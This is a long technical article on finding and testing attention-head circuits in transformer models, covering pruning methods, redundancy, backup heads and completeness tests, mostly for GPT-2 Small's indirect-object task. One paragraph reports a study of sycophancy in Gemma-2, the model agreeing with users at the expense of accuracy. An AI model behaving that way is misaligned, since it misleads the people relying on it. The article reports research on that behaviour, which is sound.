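The heads might also have dropped out because attribution patching splits a head's credit among its edges. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 7 has 150 outgoing edges and a head in layer 8 has 113. Most of these edges should matter little for IOI, because the S-inhibition signal acts mainly on the queries of the name movers. If the backup and negative name movers are included, 13 heads receive the signal.

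If the 1.21 effect of head 8.6 were split evenly over 13 edges, each would score about 0.09. A 1,950-edge circuit would exclude all 13 only if 1,950 other edges scored higher, for a total of more than 180. That is about fifty times the model's whole logit difference of about 3.6. Edge scores can add up to more than the logit difference, because they are absolute values and count the same information at every edge along its path, but an excess this large seems unlikely. The estimate is rough because the effects of single edges don't have to add up to the effect of the head.

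Spreading credit across heads could be a bigger problem for head 7.3, which has the smallest effects of the four S-inhibition heads, or under much heavier pruning. A head also needs at least one incoming edge, and each S-inhibition head receives its information from several duplicate token and induction heads, which divides the credit among its incoming edges too.

The choice of corrupted prompt could also lower the scores, since just swapping the two names leaves the positional part of the S-inhibition signal unchanged. Gu and colleagues do not describe their corrupted prompts, but edge pruning also replaces removed edges with their values on a corrupted prompt. If it used the same prompts, keeping these heads would have had little benefit there either.

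### Gradients that underrate suppression

The scores could also be low because the gradient is wrong. The name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name, and the slope $p(1 - p)$ is 0.24 there, close to its maximum of 0.25. So the attention to "Mary" is not saturated on an average prompt, although it could be on some prompts.

But the S-inhibition heads mainly affect the attention to "John", which they have already pushed down in the clean run. When a weight is close to zero, a small change in its match score barely changes it. Suppose a name mover puts 0.59 on "Mary", 0.05 on "John" and 0.36 elsewhere, and removing the whole S-inhibition signal raises the match score of "John" by 3. (Only the 0.59 comes from a measurement.) The weight on "John" rises to 0.51 and the weight on "Mary" falls to 0.30, so the weight on "Mary" minus the weight on "John" falls by 0.75. Extrapolating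 from the gradient predicts a fall of 0.23, less than a third of the true change.

The error is smaller for one head at a time. If each of the four heads supplies a quarter of the signal, ablating one shrinks the gap by 0.08, and the gradient predicts 0.06. Most of the shortfall therefore remains even with exact single-head effects, because the four add up to only 0.33 of the 0.75. Heads that jointly suppress a weight are thus partly redundant in the intact model. The low redundancy in the ten-head measurements suggests that the real curve bends less sharply than in this example.

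Hanna and colleagues' comparison on IOI is better evidence for a gradient error. They found that exact single-edge ablations gave more faithful circuits than either plain or integrated gradients. Redundancy and spread credit affect exact ablations just as much, so they don't explain the difference. Integrated gradients didn't close the gap, which suggests that something other than simple saturation is involved.

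An inaccurate gradient therefore seems the most likely of the three explanations, though the other two may also contribute. Someone could test this directly by comparing the attribution scores of the edges from the four heads to the name movers' queries with the exact effects of ablating those edges. Gu and colleagues publish no scores for individual heads or edges, so their published results aren't enough to test it.

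### Which heads other pruned circuits keep

Haider and colleagues provide a partial check by listing how many heads per layer survived three pruning methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Their own method, node pruning, learns masks for whole blocks, heads, MLPs and single neurons, but not for edges. For the other two methods, which prune edges, they counted a head as kept only if it retained its value input.

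| Method | Edges removed | Heads kept (of 144) | Layer 7 (of 12) | Layer 8 (of 12) | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 96.7% | 116 | 9 | 6 | 0.000 | 2.447 |
| Edge pruning | 94.8% | 82 | 5 | 5 | 0.952 | 0.169 |
| Node pruning | 93.7% | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.466 |

These counts can't confirm which S-inhibition heads attribution patching lost. It kept more heads than edge pruning in both layers, yet its circuit never ranked the right name above the wrong one. A head can stay in a circuit because of one or two edges unrelated to its function. So although the hybrid's circuit includes heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, their connections to the name movers may not have survived.

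Attribution patching also did far worse here than in Gu and colleagues' experiment, with a logit difference of −0.18 instead of 3.13. Haider and colleagues pruned more heavily, to about 1,060 edges, which may account for some of the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues also found very poor circuits at a similar sparsity. The two accuracy columns are not comparable, because Haider and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of prompts on which the right name gets the higher logit.

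Node pruning reached the highest accuracy even though it removed every head in layer 8, including S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those heads may still matter in the original model, because the pruned circuit solves the task at least partly in a different way. Training rewarded a higher score for the right name as well as a match with the model's predictions, and node pruning also removed every attention head in layer 11, including negative name mover 11.10. The circuit's logit difference was 5.01, compared with 3.62 for edge pruning's circuit, and its KL divergence was almost three times as high. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit has kept its S-inhibition heads.

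### Cooperation outside GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit

Haider and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2-1B on IOI, keeping 58 of its 512 heads, and report that some of the remaining heads are S-inhibition heads. They identified these heads by their attention patterns and their direct contributions to the logit difference. In GPT-2 Small, however, S-inhibition heads work indirectly, through the name movers. The heads they label this way also make a negative contribution, which is puzzling because it favours the repeated name. They did not test whether these heads cooperate with any others.

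Evidence from other behaviours is still thin. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2. They used 948 situations and three sets of instructions, which produced warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding sycophancy. Adding eight directions in the residual stream to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the warm behaviour, 98% of the approval-seeking behaviour and 40% of the conflict-avoiding behaviour. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run had little effect. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the disruption was at most 6.3% of that caused by zeroing the whole layer.

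In these intervention experiments, a signal that is sufficient but not necessary suggests redundancy rather than cooperation. The interventions act on directions that many components may share, so they don't identify which heads are redundant. Jain and colleagues also report that the three kinds of sycophancy use largely the same attention heads, and that only the warmth version has specialised heads.

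Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim about cooperation in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They measured synergy statistically. While a model generated 100 tokens in response to a prompt, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information about the future of these values was available only from both heads together (synergy) and how much was available from either one alone (redundancy). They averaged each head's scores over its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and compared the two rankings to give each head a single rank. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic in several model families, while those in the early and late layers were more redundant.

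This differs from the synergy that Aghilar and colleagues measured. The length of a head's output vector does not show what the head wrote, and the activity of two heads can be statistically linked without either one affecting what the other contributes to the answer.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed up with interventions in four models. The units were attention heads in three models and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are alternative sub-networks that the model chooses between for each token. Switching units off in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of units reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random units or to the most redundant ones.

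These results suggest that the highly ranked heads matter as a group, but they don't establish that the heads cooperate. Independent heads with large single effects would produce the same damage. The random comparison sets were also spread across the whole model, so the difference might only reflect middle-layer heads mattering more than others. Showing cooperation would require ablating the same heads separately and together, then comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects.

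## Choosing how far and in what order to prune

Anyone extracting a circuit has to choose what to prune, how to score it, how much to remove, and whether to remove it all at once or in stages. Pruning heads takes less computation than pruning edges because a model has far fewer heads. However, a head-level circuit keeps every connection between its heads, so it shows which heads take part but not which connections matter. Pruning edges shows which connections matter, but it splits each head's measured importance among its edges.

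### How far early work could prune

The early evidence comes mostly from translation models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French model with 96 heads that read the English sentence, 96 that track the French output and 96 that connect the two. They zero-ablated the English-reading heads one at a time and measured BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Only 8 of the 96 removals had a statistically significant effect, and four of those raised the score.

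Joint pruning could not go nearly as far. The team ranked all the heads in each model and removed them 10% at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before performance dropped noticeably. BERT, an older Google language model, could lose about 40% when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 50% to 60% on three other tasks. Beyond these levels, performance fell sharply.

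The effects of removing each of the 96 English-reading heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.5 BLEU points, but removing 80% of these heads lowered BLEU from 36 to about 30.

Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the average of $|a_h^\top \, \partial L / \partial a_h|$, where $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the model's loss. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. It only estimates the effect of ablating a head, but it gave better results than ranking heads by the measured effect of ablating each one alone. This may be because it takes the absolute value on each example, so a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others still scores highly.

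Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned much further, but they kept training the model while pruning. They gave each head a gate, much like the masks in edge pruning, and penalised open gates. An English-to-Russian model kept 10 of the 48 heads in its encoder, which reads the English, and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, a model with four heads left lost 0.25 BLEU. When the team pruned all three kinds of head, they removed 60% of the heads and lost about 0.24 BLEU.

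Retraining probably explains part of the difference from the earlier 20%, although the models, languages and selection methods also differed. Retraining also changed what the remaining heads did, and some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Such changes are harmless when the aim is a smaller model, but a circuit is supposed to describe the model as it was before pruning.

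### Scoring heads by weights and activations

Compression research has since produced cheaper scores that need no gradients. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, introduced one called FLAP. If an activation barely changes from one input to the next, its average can replace it with little harm. FLAP therefore scores an activation channel $j$ as

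$$S_j = \mathrm{Var}(X_j) \cdot \lVert W_j \rVert^2$$

where $X_j$ is the channel's activation and $W_j$ the weights that read it. The method standardises the scores within each layer so that layers can be compared. It then removes the lowest-scoring channels and adds their average contribution back as a constant, which amounts to mean ablation.

On LLaMA-7B, pruning 20% raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) from 12.6 to 14.6, and pruning 50% raised it to 31.8. Circuits are far sparser than this, but they only have to preserve one behaviour.

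In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested whether FLAP could find circuits. They applied it to whole heads, without the added constant, in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a repeated name (induction) and completing Python docstrings. They measured performance as the share of the model's logit difference that the kept heads restored when all other heads had corrupted activations. For comparison, they also found circuits with an automated version of path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used to find their IOI circuit.

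FLAP's score is based on how much a head's activations vary between prompts, regardless of the task, so it can be high for a head that doesn't affect the answer and low for one that does. Andersen and colleagues therefore added a contrastive score, $|W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}} \rVert$, which is high when a head's activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts.

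The paper's appendix defines the contrastive score differently, as the absolute difference between a head's FLAP scores on the two sets of prompts. The two versions can rank heads differently. For example, a head that copies "Mary" on the clean prompt and another name on the corrupted one has different activations but perhaps similar variance, so it would score high on the first version and low on the second. Anyone reusing the method should check which version the code implements.

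On GPT-2 Small, pruning with FLAP had to keep 55% of the heads on average to match the performance of the path patching circuits, while pruning with the contrastive score had to keep 32%. The benefit varied by task. On induction, FLAP first removed a head from the path patching circuit at 13% head sparsity, and the contrastive score first did so at 57%. On IOI, FLAP had removed half of the circuit's heads by 92% sparsity and the contrastive score by 90%, so the contrastive score brought no gain at that level of sparsity.

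### Cliff points and merged sets

To decide where to stop pruning, Andersen and colleagues looked for cliff points, the sparsity levels at which performance suddenly drops. They considered three stopping points: just before the first drop beyond 60% sparsity, just before the largest drop beyond 60%, and at a fixed level of 75%.

They also merged the heads kept by the two scores. The contrastive score can miss heads that a task needs but that behave similarly on both prompts, such as previous-token heads. FLAP may keep these. The table shows performance on Qwen2.5-7B, with sparsity by heads in brackets.

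| Task | FLAP | Contrastive | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 9% (75%) | 71% (72%) | 82% (61%) |
| Greater-Than | 30% (75%) | 84% (83%) | 88% (70%) |
| Pronouns | 2% (75%) | 21% (68%) | 71% (59%) |
| Induction | 77% (81%) | 62% (87%) | 93% (74%) |
| Docstring | 36% (75%) | 71% (67%) | 74% (57%) |

FLAP kept exactly 195 of the 784 heads on four of the five tasks, which suggests those cuts came from the fixed 75% option rather than from a cliff in performance. On IOI, most of the performance was already gone by then. A search that starts at 60% can't detect an earlier collapse, so the 9% may be due as much to the stopping rule as to FLAP's ranking.

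The final step runs path patching on the merged set only. Across the four models and five tasks, merging removed 56% to 74% of the heads, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching on the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the procedure found a circuit of 19 heads with 82% of the performance, compared with 21 heads and 97% for ordinary path patching.

Path patching cannot recover a head that the first cut removed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the merged sets contained only 60% to 79% of the heads in the path patching circuits. The previous section's hybrid method for edges has the same weakness, so its first cut is loose.

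### Undervalued heads or joint importance

Andersen and colleagues say that pruning falls short of path patching partly because it ignores how heads interact, but they don't test this. Pruning can also remove a head that matters a great deal by itself if the pruning score measures the wrong thing.

For Qwen2.5-7B on IOI, replacing FLAP with the contrastive score raised performance from 9% to 71% at nearly the same sparsity. Both methods score heads individually, so most of the difference could come from FLAP undervaluing task-specific heads. But FLAP might still have removed an entire group of redundant heads, while the contrastive score happened to keep at least one of them.

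The pronoun results look more like joint importance. FLAP's 195 heads kept 2% of the performance, the contrastive score's 250 kept 21%, and the merged set's 317 kept 71%. If the merged set is exactly the union of the other two, adding the 67 heads found only by FLAP to the contrastive set raised performance by 50 percentage points. The same 67 heads contributed almost nothing in FLAP's own set, as expected if they depend on heads that only the contrastive score kept.

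This argument has two gaps. Andersen and colleagues tried several combinations of stopping points, so the merged set may come from different cuts. They also don't report the performance of the 128 shared heads alone. If it was well below zero, the 67 heads may have helped FLAP's set a lot too.

Comparing the loss from removing all the heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone would help show whether the score undervalued the heads or they matter jointly. If the two roughly match, the score probably undervalued them. A large gap in either direction suggests joint importance, although opposite interactions can cancel out and hide it.

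### One cut or several

The four-head example shows why several cuts can work better than one. Pruning half the heads at once by their noising scores removes both redundant heads, A and B, and leaves a circuit that scores 1.0. If the first cut removes only A, rescoring the remaining heads shows that B matters. The next cut removes C or D, and the circuit scores 3.5, the best possible for two heads. Rescoring helps only if each cut is small enough to leave part of a redundant group in place.

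Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, combined gradual pruning with retraining on IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and docstring completion. The eight models were GPT-2 Small and versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters. Each round works as follows:

1. Rank the remaining edges by integrated gradients and remove the lowest 30%.
2. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the circuit reproduces the original model's predictions.
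3. Keep the cut if task accuracy stays within 0.05 of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.
4. Otherwise, restore the previous state and halve the cut, down to a minimum of 5%.

Senthil Kumar then tried to reach the same circuit sizes with fewer cuts, also with retraining. The table gives the median accuracy over the 32 task-model combinations, grouped by the size of the gradual method's circuit.

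| Edges in circuit | Combinations | Gradual | Five cuts | One cut | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 7 | 0.965 | 0.450 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| 17 to 200 | 10 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.533 | 0.250 |
| More than 200 | 15 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.823 | 0.479 |

Pruning in five cuts did as well as gradual pruning above 200 edges, but far worse at 16 or fewer. The amount of retraining is unlikely to explain that gap, because the five-cut version could use more of it, up to 10,000 training steps. Gradual pruning takes about 16 rounds to shrink a graph from 3,537 edges to 12 if each round removes 30% of the remaining edges, which amounts to up to 8,000 steps if every round succeeds. The single cut had only 2,000 steps, so its result is harder to interpret.

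The top row is also the least certain, because it covers seven combinations and one random seed, and six of the seven appear to involve the two Gemma models. The shorter routes had an advantage because Senthil Kumar supplied their final size in advance and did not apply the perplexity limit to them.

### Gradual pruning without retraining

Most circuit work keeps the model's weights fixed, so the version of this experiment without retraining is more relevant to it. With fixed weights, the same gradual search produced circuits 7.4 times as large, on average, as those with retraining. Ranking all the edges once by integrated gradients produced circuits 8.1 times as large as those with retraining, so repeated rescoring alone reduced circuit size by only about 9%.

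Judging by the per-task averages, rescoring made induction circuits about a third smaller but IOI circuits 28% larger. The gradual search may have stopped too early on IOI, since it ends when its smallest cuts fail. Early cuts of 30% can also remove hundreds of edges at once, including whole redundant groups.

The choice of score mattered much more. With retraining, removing edges in random order gave circuits a median of 50 times as large as ranking them by integrated gradients.

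### The circuit belongs to the retrained model

Retraining produces smaller circuits partly by changing how the model does the task. The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but matching answers can come from different mechanisms.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit has 58 of 2,041 edges. The total number of edges is lower than usual because all the heads in a layer share one input. The circuit includes 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It lacks three of the eight backup name movers and all the previous token heads. A circuit of similar accuracy from the original weights has 61 heads, including 25 of those 26.

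Senthil Kumar also altered the signal from the S-inhibition heads to see whether the answer would flip, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. The answer flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 74% in the circuit from the original weights and 65% in the unmodified model. He presents this as evidence that condensation kept the mechanism. The result also suggests that the original model has other ways to reach the answer that the condensed circuit lacks, possibly through redundant heads.

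In another experiment, he trained masks and an adapter together without the gradual procedure. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, this produced a valid circuit of five edges. Five edges can carry the output of at most five heads, so the retrained model can't be using the full mechanism that Wang and colleagues described.

### Models trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a model that is sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They then pruned each model with learned masks and mean ablation on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. In these circuits, an edge is a single non-zero weight. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were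 about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. Its four main components have only 41 edges in the whole model, so a person can also check what pruning left out.

Sparse training did not remove all redundancy. While simplifying one circuit by hand, Gao and colleagues deleted some components that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that this can hide cases where one component serves several purposes. A circuit simplified this way leaves out some of the parts that do the job, so a published version should include a list of the merged parts.

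A 2026 LessWrong post, "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful", criticised this work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) lists the post among its references. Unfaithful circuits are possible because the pruning method trains the masks to do well on the task with few components, but doesn't require the circuit to match the model's own predictions. The masks could therefore select components that solve the task differently from the full model, as node pruning may have done on IOI.

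Gao and colleagues have some evidence against this. Removing the circuit's components from the full model severely harmed performance, so the model does rely on them. They also tested a prediction from one circuit, which computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. A longer list should weaken that signal, and the unpruned model did fail on longer lists. This supports the account of that circuit, but not necessarily the accounts of the circuits for the other 19 tasks.

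These sparse models also take a lot of compute to train relative to their capability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models. Their method for linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one has only preliminary results. Pruning is still the more direct option for explaining a particular existing model.

### A working rule for choosing a cut

No single sparsity target suits every task. Senthil Kumar's method returned circuits of between 3 and 1,976 edges under the same accuracy rule. It makes more sense to fix the acceptable loss first and let the size follow. The steps below combine practices from several studies, none of which tested them together:

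1. Set the largest acceptable loss, and choose a measure that compares the circuit with the full model, such as KL divergence.
2. If the model is too large to test every edge, start with a loose cut by heads. Keep any head that ranks highly on either of two different scores, at least one of them specific to the task.
3. Prune edges in small steps and rescore after each one. Removing 30% of the remaining edges is a reasonable start, with smaller cuts once the loss begins to rise.
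4. Record performance from the first cut onwards, along with what each cut removed. If a cut exceeds the acceptable loss, restore it and try half as much.
5. Keep the weights fixed if the circuit is meant to explain the original model, even if the result is larger.

The clearest sign of pruning too far is a cut that reduces performance much more than expected from the scores of the removed parts. Such a cut may have removed the last members of a redundant group, so the next attempt should split the cut into smaller ones.

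A sudden rise in a remaining head's score is an earlier warning. When B's score rises after A is removed, the four-head circuit still performs perfectly, but it now depends on B alone. The circuit's description should mention A as a possible substitute for B.

Performance above 100% is also a warning sign, because pruning may have removed heads that lower the score. FLAP's circuit for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Large reached 107% of the full model's logit difference.

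Pruning can remove most of a circuit's backup heads long before performance first drops sharply, so a flat performance curve does not show that a cut was safe. Finding those losses requires a completeness test.

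## Testing a sparse circuit for missing heads

The table gives the results of four tests for missing heads in two versions of the four-head example. In the first, A and B are redundant, and ACDC returned a circuit of A, C and D, which scores the full 4 points without B. In the second, we suppose that A and B cooperate and that a pruning procedure has again removed B.

| Test | B redundant with A | B cooperating with A |
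|---|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone | 4 of 4, looks fine | 1 of 4, something is missing |
| Remove the circuit from the model | 3 left, something is missing | 0 left, looks fine |
| Remove A from both the circuit and the model | circuit 1, model 4 | circuit 1, model 1 |
| Ablate A and B separately, then together | 0 and 0, then 3 | 3 and 3, then 3 |

Running the circuit alone reveals only missing cooperating heads, and removing the circuit reveals only missing redundant ones. The last test reveals both, but someone must already suspect head B to run it, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take less work.

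### Run the circuit alone

The ordinary faithfulness test is to ablate everything outside the circuit, run the circuit on prompts not used for pruning, and compare it with the full model. This takes about one extra forward pass per prompt, plus the passes needed to compute the replacement activations.

The result depends heavily on how the test is set up. Miller and colleagues list six choices that every such test requires: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to do this to the circuit or to the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

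They then varied some of these choices on the hand-made IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Ablating with swapped inputs gave lower scores than ablating with averages. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The version closest to the original claim, which used edges at specific positions, had a median well over 100%, so the rest of the model lowered the score on balance.

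An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the score is divided by a logit difference close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Errors can cancel within a single prompt too. A commenter on *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* warns that a search can reach almost any result with very few nodes by ablating important nodes whose effects offset each other. The commenter suggests ablating nodes stochastically instead of completely. Stochastic ablation would probably break a cancellation that depends on one exact set of ablated nodes.

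Whether a component counts as missing can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny compiled transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not when the ablation swaps in values from another input, because the positions are the same. Three pruning methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit matched the ablation.

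For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and with averages over similar prompts if the circuit should only choose between the names. According to a discussion under their LessWrong post, averages over general web text should work as well as zeros when the circuit should include both steps.

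### Remove the circuit from the model

The reverse test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is missing components that can perform it. This test takes as much compute as the previous one.

There are two ways to test a sparse circuit for missing heads, and only the first can detect dormant backups. The first is to ablate the circuit on a clean prompt, which lets the remaining heads respond, so a backup can take over. The second is to run a corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations of everything outside the circuit. A dormant backup then keeps the near-zero output it had in the intact model, so this test misses it.

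In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) call a circuit complete if the model can no longer do the task once the circuit is removed. They compared ACDC with their own method, which learns masks and penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. Both methods kept about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, and the team tested the resulting circuits with zero ablation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

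| Task | ACDC circuit alone | Model without it | Learned circuit alone | Model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2 | 54.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| IOI | 51.6 | 50.6 | 100 | 57.5 |
| Recalling facts | 0.1 | 5.0 | 96.6 | 0.3 |

These numbers give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that the model still performs adequately without the circuits found by existing methods. Agreement and IOI appear to be choices between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model without ACDC's circuit scores close to that on both. On IOI, removing ACDC's circuit lowered the score more than removing the team's own circuit. Only the 5% on facts is clear evidence that ACDC missed something.

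The results are much stronger evidence that ACDC's circuits fail when run alone with zero ablation. Yu and colleagues apply the IOI result to the hand-made circuit too, but the table covers only the circuit ACDC found. ACDC had also selected its circuits using swapped inputs, so by Miller and colleagues' argument, they were tested on a different task from the one they were selected for.

Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation by arguing that replacing activations with those from swapped inputs removes too little information. On IOI, the clean and swapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. This doesn't show that the swapped activations still carry the original answer, because the identity of a name may take up only a small part of the vector.

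A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of other removals, since zeroing any 3% of a model's edges might ruin its performance. A score far below chance doesn't show that the removal was clean either, because a model that picks the wrong answer 79% of the time still has the information it needs to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

### Compare the damage with other removals

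In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLPs by attribution score. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They zero-ablated each circuit and, as a control, compared the damage with that from ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs.

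Removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did on most tasks, the main exception being Boolean logic. But removing a different task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did on average. With relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed backwards from layer to layer, the difference was 5.4 points. So a collapse in accuracy after a circuit is removed doesn't show that the circuit is specific to its task, let alone complete.

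MLPs probably explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start-of-text token. The result is therefore weaker evidence about circuits made only of heads.

Circuits built from individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied much more between prompts. Li and Subramani measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLPs under integrated gradients, and 3.9% for neurons.

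Keeping only the components that appear on at least half the prompts can itself lose heads. If one head does a job on 60% of prompts and another does it on the remaining 40%, the circuit contains only the first. This can happen even when consistency is high, because consistency is an average over all the components.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied matched random sets to groups of heads. Xu first clustered heads that focused their attention on the same prompts, then tested one cluster at a time:

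1. Record the loss, the accuracy and the score of the correct token on 2,000 prompts.
2. Zero-ablate the whole group and record the changes.
3. Do the same for five random groups of the same size, drawn from the other heads.
4. Pass the group if all three measures get worse and at least one lies well outside the range of the random groups.

The table gives the change in loss, where a positive number means damage. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the other two are dense models.

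| Model and text | Heads | Group | Random groups | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural text, discovery prompts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |
| OLMoE, natural text, other prompts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | fail |

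Xu found the OLMoE group of heads only after sorting the prompts by which experts the model used. The clustering in that subset of prompts was about three standard deviations stronger than in random subsets, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. So heads that are active together may look like a circuit without supporting the behaviour.

Xu's conclusion that a group whose removal helps cannot be a circuit is too strict, because some heads serve to lower the score. Wang and colleagues found that removing both negative name movers raises the IOI circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, so these two heads would fail Xu's test. The test can also reject heads that have good backups. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 Small lowers its logit difference by only 5%, which may not stand out from the effect of removing random groups.

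The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. In the natural-text test on Pythia 1B, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05. The loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to all the others, so the competing logits must have fallen by almost as much. Xu reads the small rise in loss as a sign that later layers make up for the missing heads, but a uniform drop in logits changes no predictions, so there is nothing to make up for. The group does matter somewhat, because accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. Measuring the difference between the correct token's logit and a competing token's would have cancelled the uniform part of the drop.

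Five random groups are also too few. A group no different from the others has a one in six chance of doing more damage than all five. Lowering that chance to one in twenty requires 19 random groups.

### Remove the same heads from circuit and model

For each set of heads removed, Wang and colleagues' completeness test runs every prompt twice, once through the circuit and once through the model. They tried ten random sets, the set of heads in each role, and ten sets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. For 26 heads, such a search tries at most 351 of the 67 million possible sets.

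They report small gaps for the random sets and the roles, but their other figures suggest that the name movers may be an exception. The circuit scores 2.11 without its three name movers. Removing the same heads from the full model lowers its score by 5%, which would leave it at about 3.38, so the gap is 1.27. The two scores come from different experiments, and the intact circuit scored 2.62 in the one that gives 2.11, lower than the 3.10 implied by its 87% faithfulness. Even so, the circuit lost 19% of its score and the model only 5%, although the circuit includes the eight backup heads.

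The greedy search found much larger gaps, up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several roles, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. Each of the four sets they list contains at least one previous token head and one induction head. One possible reason for the gaps is that the model has other ways to detect the repeated name that the circuit lacks. No one seems to have investigated this further.

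However, the greedy search did not distinguish good circuits from bad ones. It found similarly large gaps in the 13-head circuit without backups, even though tests with random sets of heads and whole roles had clearly shown that circuit to be less complete. Both circuits may lack the same heads, or a worst-case search may find a large gap in almost any sparse circuit. A large greedy gap is therefore most useful for identifying which heads to investigate.

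The LessWrong post *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* argues that Wang and colleagues' three criteria sound reasonable in words but can give counterintuitive results when written as formulas. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the criteria with statistical tests that don't require a search through possible circuits.

### Compare joint effects with summed effects

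A gap between the circuit and the full model shows that the circuit is missing something, but not how the missing part relates to the heads in the circuit. Testing this means ablating the heads of a group one at a time, then all together, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects. A group of $n$ heads takes $n + 1$ ablations. One could look for missing partners in GPT-2 Small by pairing each of the 26 circuit heads with each of the 118 others, for a total of 3,068 pairs. This search would still miss a backup head that acts only when three heads are ablated.

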